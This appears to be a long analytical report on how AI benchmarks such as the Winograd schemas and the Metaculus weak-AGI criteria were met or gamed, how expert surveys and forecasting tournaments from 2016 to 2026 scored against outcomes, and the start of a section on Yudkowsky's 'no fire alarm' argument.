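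Marking the answers required no judges, and posing as a child or someone with poor English could not excuse a program's mistakes. But good schemas were hard to write. Davis wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour, and abandoned many promising ideas because one version sounded unnatural or gave the answer away. The public collection stopped at 150 pairs, and researchers usually report scores on 273 of its sentences.

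The only public Winograd schema contest took place in 2016 at a major AI conference in New York. Six systems entered. Because schemas were scarce, the organizers began with a qualifying round of 60 ambiguous pronouns, many from children's books, and no system did well enough to advance to the schemas. The best scored 58 percent, and most of the others contained little beyond the knowledge needed for the examples already in print. Each question had two choices, so if six people had answered by tossing coins, there would have been a better than even chance that at least one of them matched the winning score.

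### From chance to 90 percent

Progress was still slow in 2018. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on the original Winograd sentences came that year, with a score of 57.1 percent. According to Kocijan and colleagues, one system reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 and another reached 90.1 percent that November.

The successful systems were language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict missing words. To use one on the trophy sentence, a researcher replaces "it" with a blank and compares two numbers:

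P(trophy | the rest of the sentence) and P(suitcase | the rest of the sentence)

The language model's answer is the option with the higher probability. These probabilities are statistics about words, which Levesque had meant to rule out, but he had in mind simple counts, such as the number of Google results for a phrase. A language model's estimate depends on the whole sentence, including the combination of "doesn't fit" and "large," so the rule against common word pairs did not prevent this method from working.

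The rest of the improvement came from practice on similar problems. Levesque's group published no training set because they wanted to test programs that already understood pronouns. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released WinoGrande, about 44,000 problems that paid online workers had written in the style of Winograd schemas. An algorithm discarded many problems that a simple classifier could solve from statistical patterns in the wording. People scored 94 percent on WinoGrande, and the best model scored 79 percent. After training on WinoGrande, the same kind of model scored the 90.1 percent on Levesque's much smaller set. Models came close to human scores on WinoGrande itself within about two years.

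### Why the challenge fell

Faulty questions explain only a small part of the result. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 sentences broke the rule about word associations. In one of them, something needs repairing after a tree crashes through a roof, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would average 155 correct answers, or 57 percent, far below what the models of late 2019 scored.

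Yanai Elazar and colleagues offered a broader explanation in 2021, blaming lax marking, remaining flaws in the questions and the leakage of relevant knowledge from the models' enormous training data. Marking each sentence separately is lax because a program that ignores the changed word still gets exactly one sentence of every pair right and scores 50 percent. It would score zero if a point required both. A system that gets 90 percent of single sentences right may get as few as 80 percent of the pairs right. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for all these problems, existing models' scores fell substantially.

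Several people had predicted the outcome. Douglas Hofstadter, whose earlier prediction about chess had been wrong, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would lead to ultra-clever brute-force techniques without addressing the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could solve it with enough resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he did most of the work on the 72.5 percent system. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's creators whether success on the schemas would by itself convince them that a program was intelligent.

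By 2022, Kocijan and colleagues had concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence. Their examples of missing common sense come from the systems of 2022 and don't settle how much later models have. But their conclusion about the test is hard to dispute. The schemas were meant to improve on the Turing test, and RoBERTa reached a human-level score of 90.1 percent on them. It could fill in blanks and classify sentences, but it could not hold a conversation and would have quickly failed the Turing test.

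Charles Ortiz and others had suggested in 2013 that machines should also explain their answers. Some of the early successful models would probably have failed this requirement, since models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation from a list. It would also have made the test harder to run. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* points out that writing a list of explanations for every question adds to an already difficult task, and that free-form explanations are difficult to mark. These would have required human judges again, which Levesque had wanted to avoid.

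### Coffee, a college degree and television

In interviews, Wozniak gave making coffee as an example of something machines could not do, and AI researchers later turned the remark into a test. A robot must enter an ordinary home it has never seen, find the coffee, the coffee machine, the water and a mug, work out the controls and make a cup. Any witness can judge the result by checking whether there is coffee in the mug. The only obvious way to cheat is to let the robot practice in that kitchen beforehand.

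Robots have made coffee under easier conditions than Wozniak's test requires. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot operating a pod machine after ten hours of training on videos of people doing the same. The robot used one known machine on a counter, while much of Wozniak's test consists of finding things. As of late 2026 there is no well-documented case of a robot passing the test in an unfamiliar home before independent witnesses.

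In 2012 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot enrolls at a university, attends classes with human students and earns a degree. Its professors grade it as they would anyone else. The test is long and broad, so a trick that works on one examiner for five minutes is unlikely to work for four years. It is also hard to run, because a university must first admit a machine. Language models now do well on many university examinations, but no robot has earned a degree in the way Goertzel described, partly because of admissions policy and partly because laboratory work and moving around a campus are difficult for robots.

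AGI Society included both the coffee test and the student test in its September 2026 survey of proposals and noted that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on several of the abilities they require. If AGI includes physical skill, which some definitions leave out, failing either test would be good evidence that a system is not AGI. It would be much weaker evidence that a system is not transformative, because transformative AI need not be humanlike.

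Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, proposed a comprehension test in the *New Yorker* in June 2014, days after the news about Goostman. A program would watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character in *Breaking Bad* considered having his partner killed. Marcus observed that a bright teenager can watch *The Simpsons* and say when to laugh, which no program could do then. Because the examiner may choose a new video, the program can't prepare for particular questions. Marcus did not at first say who would write the questions or mark the answers. In 2016 he and Praveen Paritosh suggested using many online workers.

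Current models can answer detailed questions about long videos, so much of what Marcus asked for in 2014 probably exists, but nobody has publicly run the full test with new material and an agreed marking scheme. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage later listed ten tasks, including a version of this test that requires following the plot and jokes of a new film. According to AGI Society, they counted success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance but expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

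### The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Any single task invites somebody to build a program for that task alone, as IBM did for chess. One remedy is to require several unrelated tasks of the same system. On Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, did this with four tasks that a typical college-educated person can manage. The system must be able to:

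- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of real-time play

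The rules also require a unified system, so four programs behind one menu would not count. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game. This requirement excludes Deep Blue and similar systems, but it still allows some narrow ones. One large network trained on all four tasks would satisfy it, even if the network were poor at everything else.

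A bundle of criteria also takes longer to meet than any one of them, because the question stays open until a single system has met every criterion, including the hardest. If each of four independent criteria had a 90 percent chance of being met by some date, the chance of meeting all four by then would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a tally that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, posted in February 2026. Mollick credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The tally is a fair summary of what AI could do by then, but it would not resolve the question, because the achievements belong to three different models and each has a weakness under the rules.

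The difficulty with the Turing test is choosing the judges. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so somebody has to decide what counts as an equivalent. Metaculus staff noted that Loebner judges had asked programs Winograd schemas, and said they would expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. GPT-4.5 had passed five-minute tests with ordinary participants. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one in which an opponent looks for weaknesses. A judge can change the questions after noticing that a machine is struggling, which isn't possible in an exam or a game.

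GPT-3 scored just under 90 percent on Levesque's set of Winograd schemas but only about 78 percent on WinoGrande, the example given in the rules. GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent on WinoGrande. Much stronger models have appeared since, and few people doubt that the best could meet the threshold, but laboratories now seldom report WinoGrande scores.

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, above the question's threshold of about 600. The question also limited the training data to ten SAT exams, which was a sensible precaution against contamination in 2020. Since then developers have trained their models on much of the public web, which contains many more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish what they used. Read strictly, the limit might disqualify every leading model, even though each would pass the test anyway.

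### Why a 1984 game could outlast the other criteria

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an explorer moves through an underground pyramid full of ladders, ropes, locked doors and deadly skulls. Most programs that learned Atari games used reinforcement learning, which means they tried actions, almost at random at first, and repeated the ones that led to points. This works well in games that give points every few seconds, but *Montezuma's Revenge* gives them rarely. In 2015 DeepMind's program beat a professional games tester at many Atari games but scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*.

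The first room shows why. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its rewards as 100 points for fetching the key and 300 for opening a door, with nothing before the key. To reach the key, the explorer has to go down a ladder, cross a gap, avoid a skull and climb another ladder, and most mistakes are fatal. If the route took only 20 decisions, and a random player had a one in three chance of getting each one right, it would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Until it reaches the key, it has no points to learn from. A person who sees the key and the door guesses the plan at once.

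Researchers got around this by rewarding curiosity. In 2018 an OpenAI method called random network distillation gave the program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. It measured unfamiliarity by how badly one network predicted another's output for the screen. The program occasionally visited all 24 rooms. Uber's Go-Explore did better the same year, at first by reloading saved positions, which a player with ordinary controls can't do. Programs had therefore explored the whole pyramid before the Metaculus question opened, but they had needed billions of frames. Two billion frames, at the console's 60 frames a second, take more than a year of continuous play.

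The criterion is therefore hard because of its 100-hour limit. Programs usually make one decision every four frames, or 15 a second, so 100 hours allows 5.4 million decisions. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a new curiosity method made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, or about 370 hours at 15 steps a second, while random network distillation needed 50 million, or about 930 hours. Neither program had explored all 24 rooms by then. Another well-known method had scored no points after 50 million steps. In the 2026 work on semantic options, the program was tested only in the first room and was given a list of the important locations.

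A language model starts with an advantage over all these programs, since its training text shows that keys open doors and probably includes descriptions of the game. It is weak at locating the explorer precisely and pressing the button at the right moment. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues think a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has never seen, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is now strong evidence against such a general claim. But the ARC games wait for the player to move, so the score doesn't show whether a language model can time a jump over a skull.

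During 2026 general models finished several much larger games, each with some help that the Metaculus criterion doesn't mention or seems to exclude. Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps, according to *hurtling through 2026* (2026). Nothing happens in that game until the player acts. GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game *Portal* in about 24 hours with a tool that paused the game while the model thought and told it where the player was standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Four Gemini 4 agents defeated the final dragon in *Minecraft* in 27 hours, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. They controlled their characters by writing programs that used a code library, and they died 605 times.

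The closest match for the visual part of the criterion came in December. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, reports that an agent from Lumine Research completed the game's main story in real time using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. But the agent had trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, and it is unclear whether those hours would count toward the 100-hour limit. It is a small model built to play games, and it would also have to pass the other three tests.

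This suggests that the game has lasted as a test partly because few people have a reason to finish it. By 2020 curiosity methods had made it a less interesting research problem, and the leading laboratories soon turned to language models. A company gains little by spending a week on a 1984 game when it could announce a result in mathematics. Nobody has published a run in which one system satisfies all four criteria, so Metaculus has no result to judge.

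The forecasts fit this explanation, because the median date on Metaculus moved four months later while AI improved greatly. The median was May 2, 2027 in mid-2025 and October 17, 2027 by late October 2025. In the most recent listing, the question is still open and the median is September 3, 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters. The median was already at that date by July 2026, so it may not reflect Astra.

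The delay matters to anyone who reads the date as a forecast of AI's general progress. On another Metaculus question, the median forecast is 28 months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. That count starts when a system meets the weak definition, so if the only unmet requirement is a documented game of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the count will start late and the interval will look shorter than the one people had in mind.

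## Milestones that experts dated in advance, 2016 to 2026

AI forecasts that went badly wrong, such as Piet Hut's estimate of a hundred years for Go or Simon and Newell's of ten years for chess, can't show whether progress in general was faster than expected, because people repeat the worst misses and forget the rest. A fairer test is to collect forecasts in advance from many people on a fixed list of tasks, then score the whole list. Several groups of researchers have collected such forecasts since 2016.

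### The 2016 survey

The best known of these surveys is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Each respondent saw only a few, so each task received between 24 and 52 answers.

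Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

The two versions of the question measure the same beliefs, so the answers should agree, but often they didn't. Patrick Levermore (2023), who later scored the survey, gives the example of composing a Top 40 hit. Among respondents asked to name a year, the median answer gave the task a 50 percent chance within 10 years. Respondents asked for a probability over the same 10 years gave it 27.5 percent.

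Grace and colleagues dealt with this by averaging. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, so that F_i(t) is the probability, according to person i, that the task will be feasible within t years. The group's forecast is the average over all n people,

F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

and the combined median is the time at which F(t) reaches 50 percent.

The table below gives this date for ten of the tasks, next to the median from only those respondents who had to name a year. For most outcomes up to mid-2023, it follows Scott Alexander's essay on the surveys, *Through a Glass Darkly*.

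| Task | Combined median | Median when asked for a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at *Angry Birds* | 2019 | 2020 | Not reached by mid-2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Reached in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | Not reached by mid-2023 |
| Beat the best human players at *StarCraft 2* | 2022 | 2021 | Not reached by mid-2023 |
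| Write good Python code for a simple algorithm | 2024 | 2026 | Reached in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | Reached in 2023, though scorers disagreed |
| Compose a Top 40 pop song | 2027 | 2026 | Not reached by mid-2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* best seller | 2049 | 2046 | Not reached by mid-2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | 2051 | Reached in 2025 |
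| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2066 | Largely reached in 2026 |

The mathematics dates were the furthest off. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. This was about 25 years before the survey's median date. By August 2026, according to *hurtling through 2026*, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with computer-checked proofs. The survey's milestone is slightly stricter because the machine must also choose the theorems, but 2059 would still be a plausible date only under a very strict reading.

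Robots have folded laundry in company demonstrations since 2024. The survey's task is harder because the robot must also fold as fast as a store employee. For the two creative tasks, respondents expected a hit song within about a decade and a best-selling novel only far in the future, so they did not share the popular idea that art is the last thing a machine will learn.

### Nine milestones expected, ten reached

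Levermore scored all 32 tasks in February 2023, using the answers of the respondents who had named years. He allowed 5.5 years from the survey instead of 6.5, because a task counted as feasible if a laboratory could have completed it within a further year. He then sorted the tasks by how likely the respondents had thought each one was by that point, and added up the probabilities:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9.4

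The researchers had expected AI to reach about nine milestones, and by his count it had reached ten. That looks like excellent forecasting, and it contradicts the idea that AI's progress had surprised its own researchers.

In the totals, however, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Respondents had given eight of the tasks at least an even chance, which implied about five successes, and AI had achieved four. The four failures were *StarCraft*, *Angry Birds*, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry. Respondents had given the other 24 tasks less than an even chance, which implied about four successes, and AI had achieved six. Four of those six involved language or code, and the other two were transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video. Levermore writes that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

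Levermore also calculated the experts' Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average of (p − o)² over all tasks, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times nearer, so there is no sign of a general bias toward early or late dates.

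The experts' score of 0.21 is almost the same as the 0.215 that someone could have scored by knowing that AI would reach ten of the 32 milestones, but not which ones, and giving each a probability of 31 percent. The experts did know something about the order, though. When Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31.

### Deciding whether AI had met a milestone

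All these figures depend on verdicts that reasonable people dispute. Levermore's 90 percent range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. An earlier version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave a Brier score of 0.19. Readers then persuaded him to change two verdicts. He changed *StarCraft* to not reached, because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8 percent of ranked players but did not reliably beat the champions. He changed explaining a machine's moves in a game to reached, because ChatGPT could do it. The total stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose to 0.21.

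The history essay caused a similar dispute. Levermore marked it as not reached because he could find no ChatGPT essay that had publicly earned high marks, and one teacher had rated two ChatGPT essays below average. Alexander marked it as reached in 2023. In the Python task, the system is supposed to receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models had been trained on thousands of sorting programs, and scorers disagreed about whether this broke the rule.

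A public success proves that a task is "feasible", but the lack of one doesn't prove that it isn't, since perhaps nobody tried. Leading laboratories have had little reason to spend a year on *Angry Birds*. Some apparent failures may therefore show only a lack of interest, as with *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

Alexander at first drew the same conclusion as Levermore. By his count, the 2016 respondents had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and only *Angry Birds* fell outside the range they had been 90 percent sure of. He was especially struck by their forecast of 2023 for the essay, but that date comes from only one column of the table. The combined median, which includes the people who answered in probabilities, was 2026.

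The repeat survey of summer 2022 used the same wording and drew about 740 replies. AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the new respondents expected and none later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of being reached so soon. Some had already been reached before the survey. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, yet the 2022 median for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Being asked about milestones already reached may have misled respondents, but they also overestimated the time needed for later ones. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, according to a panel of judges, met five further milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

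Alexander suspects that many respondents never worked out a date and instead named a number of years that sounded right for a hard but possible task. Somebody who always answers "seven years" would have been exactly right about essays in 2016 and six years too late in 2022. If everyone answered this way, the dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, and if everyone had a fixed date in mind, they wouldn't have moved. The median task's date moved three years later, halfway between the two. On this account, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because the number of years it favored happened to match the pace of progress that followed.

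The most distant dates, by contrast, moved closer. The median forecast fell from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam, from 2066 to 2037 for publishable theorems, and from 2046 to 2032 for a best-selling novel. The respondents of 2022 had noticed progress in mathematics and writing, even though they dated a poker victory eight years after it had happened. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reports that respondents to a survey in late 2019 already expected several near-term milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016.

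The largest survey took place in October 2023, after a year of public excitement about ChatGPT. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers on 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. Of the 32 tasks that also appeared in the 2022 survey, 21 had earlier predicted dates and 11 had later ones, and the average date moved one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that the paper compares with 2016, 15 still had later dates than in 2016, despite seven years of major progress in AI.

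The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task changed much more. It moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then fell to 2047 within 16 months. This is odd if people base the distant forecast on the near ones, and it suggests that a vivid event such as ChatGPT affects general impressions more than estimates for particular tasks. The wording of the question mattered as much as before. Respondents asked for a year put an even chance of such machines 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

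### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought some of them together with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

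Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the participants had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level | 25% | 7.2% |
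| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI did better on all four than either the superforecasters or the experts expected, and the superforecasters, who had the better forecasting records, were further off. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

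In the first round of the tournament, the superforecasters were 95 percent sure that the best score on MATH in 2024 would be below 55 percent. In July 2022, while the tournament was still running, Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7 percent to 50 percent, nearly all the progress they had expected over two years. The superforecasters raised their estimates in the later round, but the best 2024 score was still well above what most of them expected.

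The forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in green technology in the same tournament, which suggests that they were not simply cautious about technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

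Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The formula did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with any particular view of the long-term risks. On this evidence, having predicted the Olympiad gold gives a person little extra authority about what happens after AGI.

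### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's next project surveys a standing panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions.

In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one. The experts' median was 20.4 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, and the superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5 percent. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving less than 30 percent and another quarter more than 81 percent.

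The event happened about a year later with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* dates to September 8, 2026. An event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so the forecast wasn't absurd. It is harder to excuse how early the proof came, because spreading the panel's 20 percent evenly over the time available puts only about 4 to 7 percent in the first 13 months.

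The resolution rules make the panel look slightly more pessimistic than it was. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognizes it. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A forecast for 2030 therefore concerned a solution published by 2028. For the one problem solved before, the Poincaré conjecture, the process took seven years. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI will not claim the prize. The panel's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no," more than a year after AI produced the proof.

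Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, had read the rules closely and gave probabilities of 2 percent by 2027, 40 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. He based his higher figures mostly on a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland was unsure whether to treat this as information or as publicity. One of the problems was solved almost exactly when Hassabis had suggested, but not by Google DeepMind.

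Other forecasters did no better than the panel. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus (2021) for the next solution to any Millennium Prize Problem, by people or machines, was July 2030. A dozen users had also guessed when someone would disprove the conjecture that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, with a median of 2081. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) had drawn 230 forecasters, who together gave AI a 38 percent chance of solving the next problem. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) also required that the AI work alone and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Its median was December 2035, though from only 17 people.

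The panel's forecasts of time horizons began to look too low even sooner. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80 percent. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest horizon any model would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress that the panel expected over eight months had arrived in less than three weeks. The experts had expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, the superforecasters in 2028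 and a sample of the public in 2037.

Despite such surprises and a year of rapid progress on benchmarks, the panel has so far only slightly raised its estimate of how transformative AI will be. The same survey repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though both groups answered before the Navier–Stokes result.

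### Forecasts for a single year

People who follow AI closely can do much better over a short period. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey about the coming year, run by a group called AI Digest. Most of those with a background in AI were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

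| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
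| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Of the other three, one was too high and two were too low, with the largest error on Cybench. Some respondents had thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, and several didn't extrapolate the trend at all. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, with scores of 24 percent on FrontierMath and nearly 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who answered late had smaller gains left to predict. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

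Revenue was almost double the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, and many respondents assumed it would double or triple. But even tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, and it grew almost fivefold. The respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high," which it did. But they greatly overestimated how many Americans would worry about technology.

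A smaller set of forecasts, in *hurtling through 2026*, had a similar outcome. Made in January, they covered two tasks in each of five areas, one with about an 80 percent chance of being done by December and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. By August mathematics was well ahead of these forecasts. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and the author thought the harder task, a paper fit for a top journal, had essentially been done. Video and practical arrangements were roughly on schedule. Nobody had shown an AI planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from planning a wedding with 100 guests.

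### Which milestones people misjudged

Progress outran expectations most clearly in mathematics. AI researchers in 2016, superforecasters in 2022 and the expert panel in 2025 all expected its big milestones later than they came. Forecasts for tests of reading, general knowledge and coding were mostly too late as well, but by smaller amounts. Milestones in physical work and several video games came later than the 2016 respondents expected. Their forecasts suggest that they judged tasks partly by how hard people find them, since they put the theorems, the Putnam and the best seller decades away, and *Angry Birds* and laundry only a few years away.

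Forecasters' accuracy depended on the kind of question as well as the subject. They did well when a benchmark had a published score, a visible trend and a deadline about a year away. They did badly on first-time events, such as an Olympiad gold medal, where there was no trend to extrapolate. FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems are both hard mathematics, but forecasters were right about one and far too cautious about the other.

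The most dramatic examples are a biased sample. In 2026, a milestone that experts dated to 2050 can be early or still pending, but it can't yet be late, so a search of old surveys for distant dates will find only early arrivals. The fair comparison is among tasks whose dates have passed. By mid-2026, the dates from respondents who named a year had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks from 2016. As of 2023, eight of those dates had passed, and AI had met only half of them.

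The revenue forecast bears most directly on transformative AI because it concerns what customers paid rather than what a model can do in a test. In 2025 a group unusually confident about AI was nearly right about the benchmarks but far too low on sales. Skeptics of benchmarks would have expected the sales forecast to be too high, and many people expect economic effects to lag behind abilities, as they did with electricity. However, sales do not measure productivity, and $30 billion a year is small beside the American economy.

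## Early-warning signs and the argument that none would be heeded, 2017 to 2021

The expert surveys collected forecasts of when AI would reach a milestone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, questioned whether reaching one would make anybody act. In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", he was answering people who thought AGI was too distant to prepare for and who, in effect, proposed to wait for a sign. He argued that no sign short of AGI itself would persuade them to prepare.

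### The smoke-filled room

The argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a small room and, after a few minutes, let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10 percent did. They also tested eight groups of three real participants, and in five of these nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

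Students who were alone had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke. If three students together had each decided independently with that same chance, at least one would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent, of the groups. Someone actually reported it in three groups in eight, the rate expected if each student's chance of reporting had fallen to about 15 percent.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same, and everyone concludes that there is no emergency. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish because it creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows. It has this effect even though most alarms are false and smoke coming from under a door is a better sign of fire.

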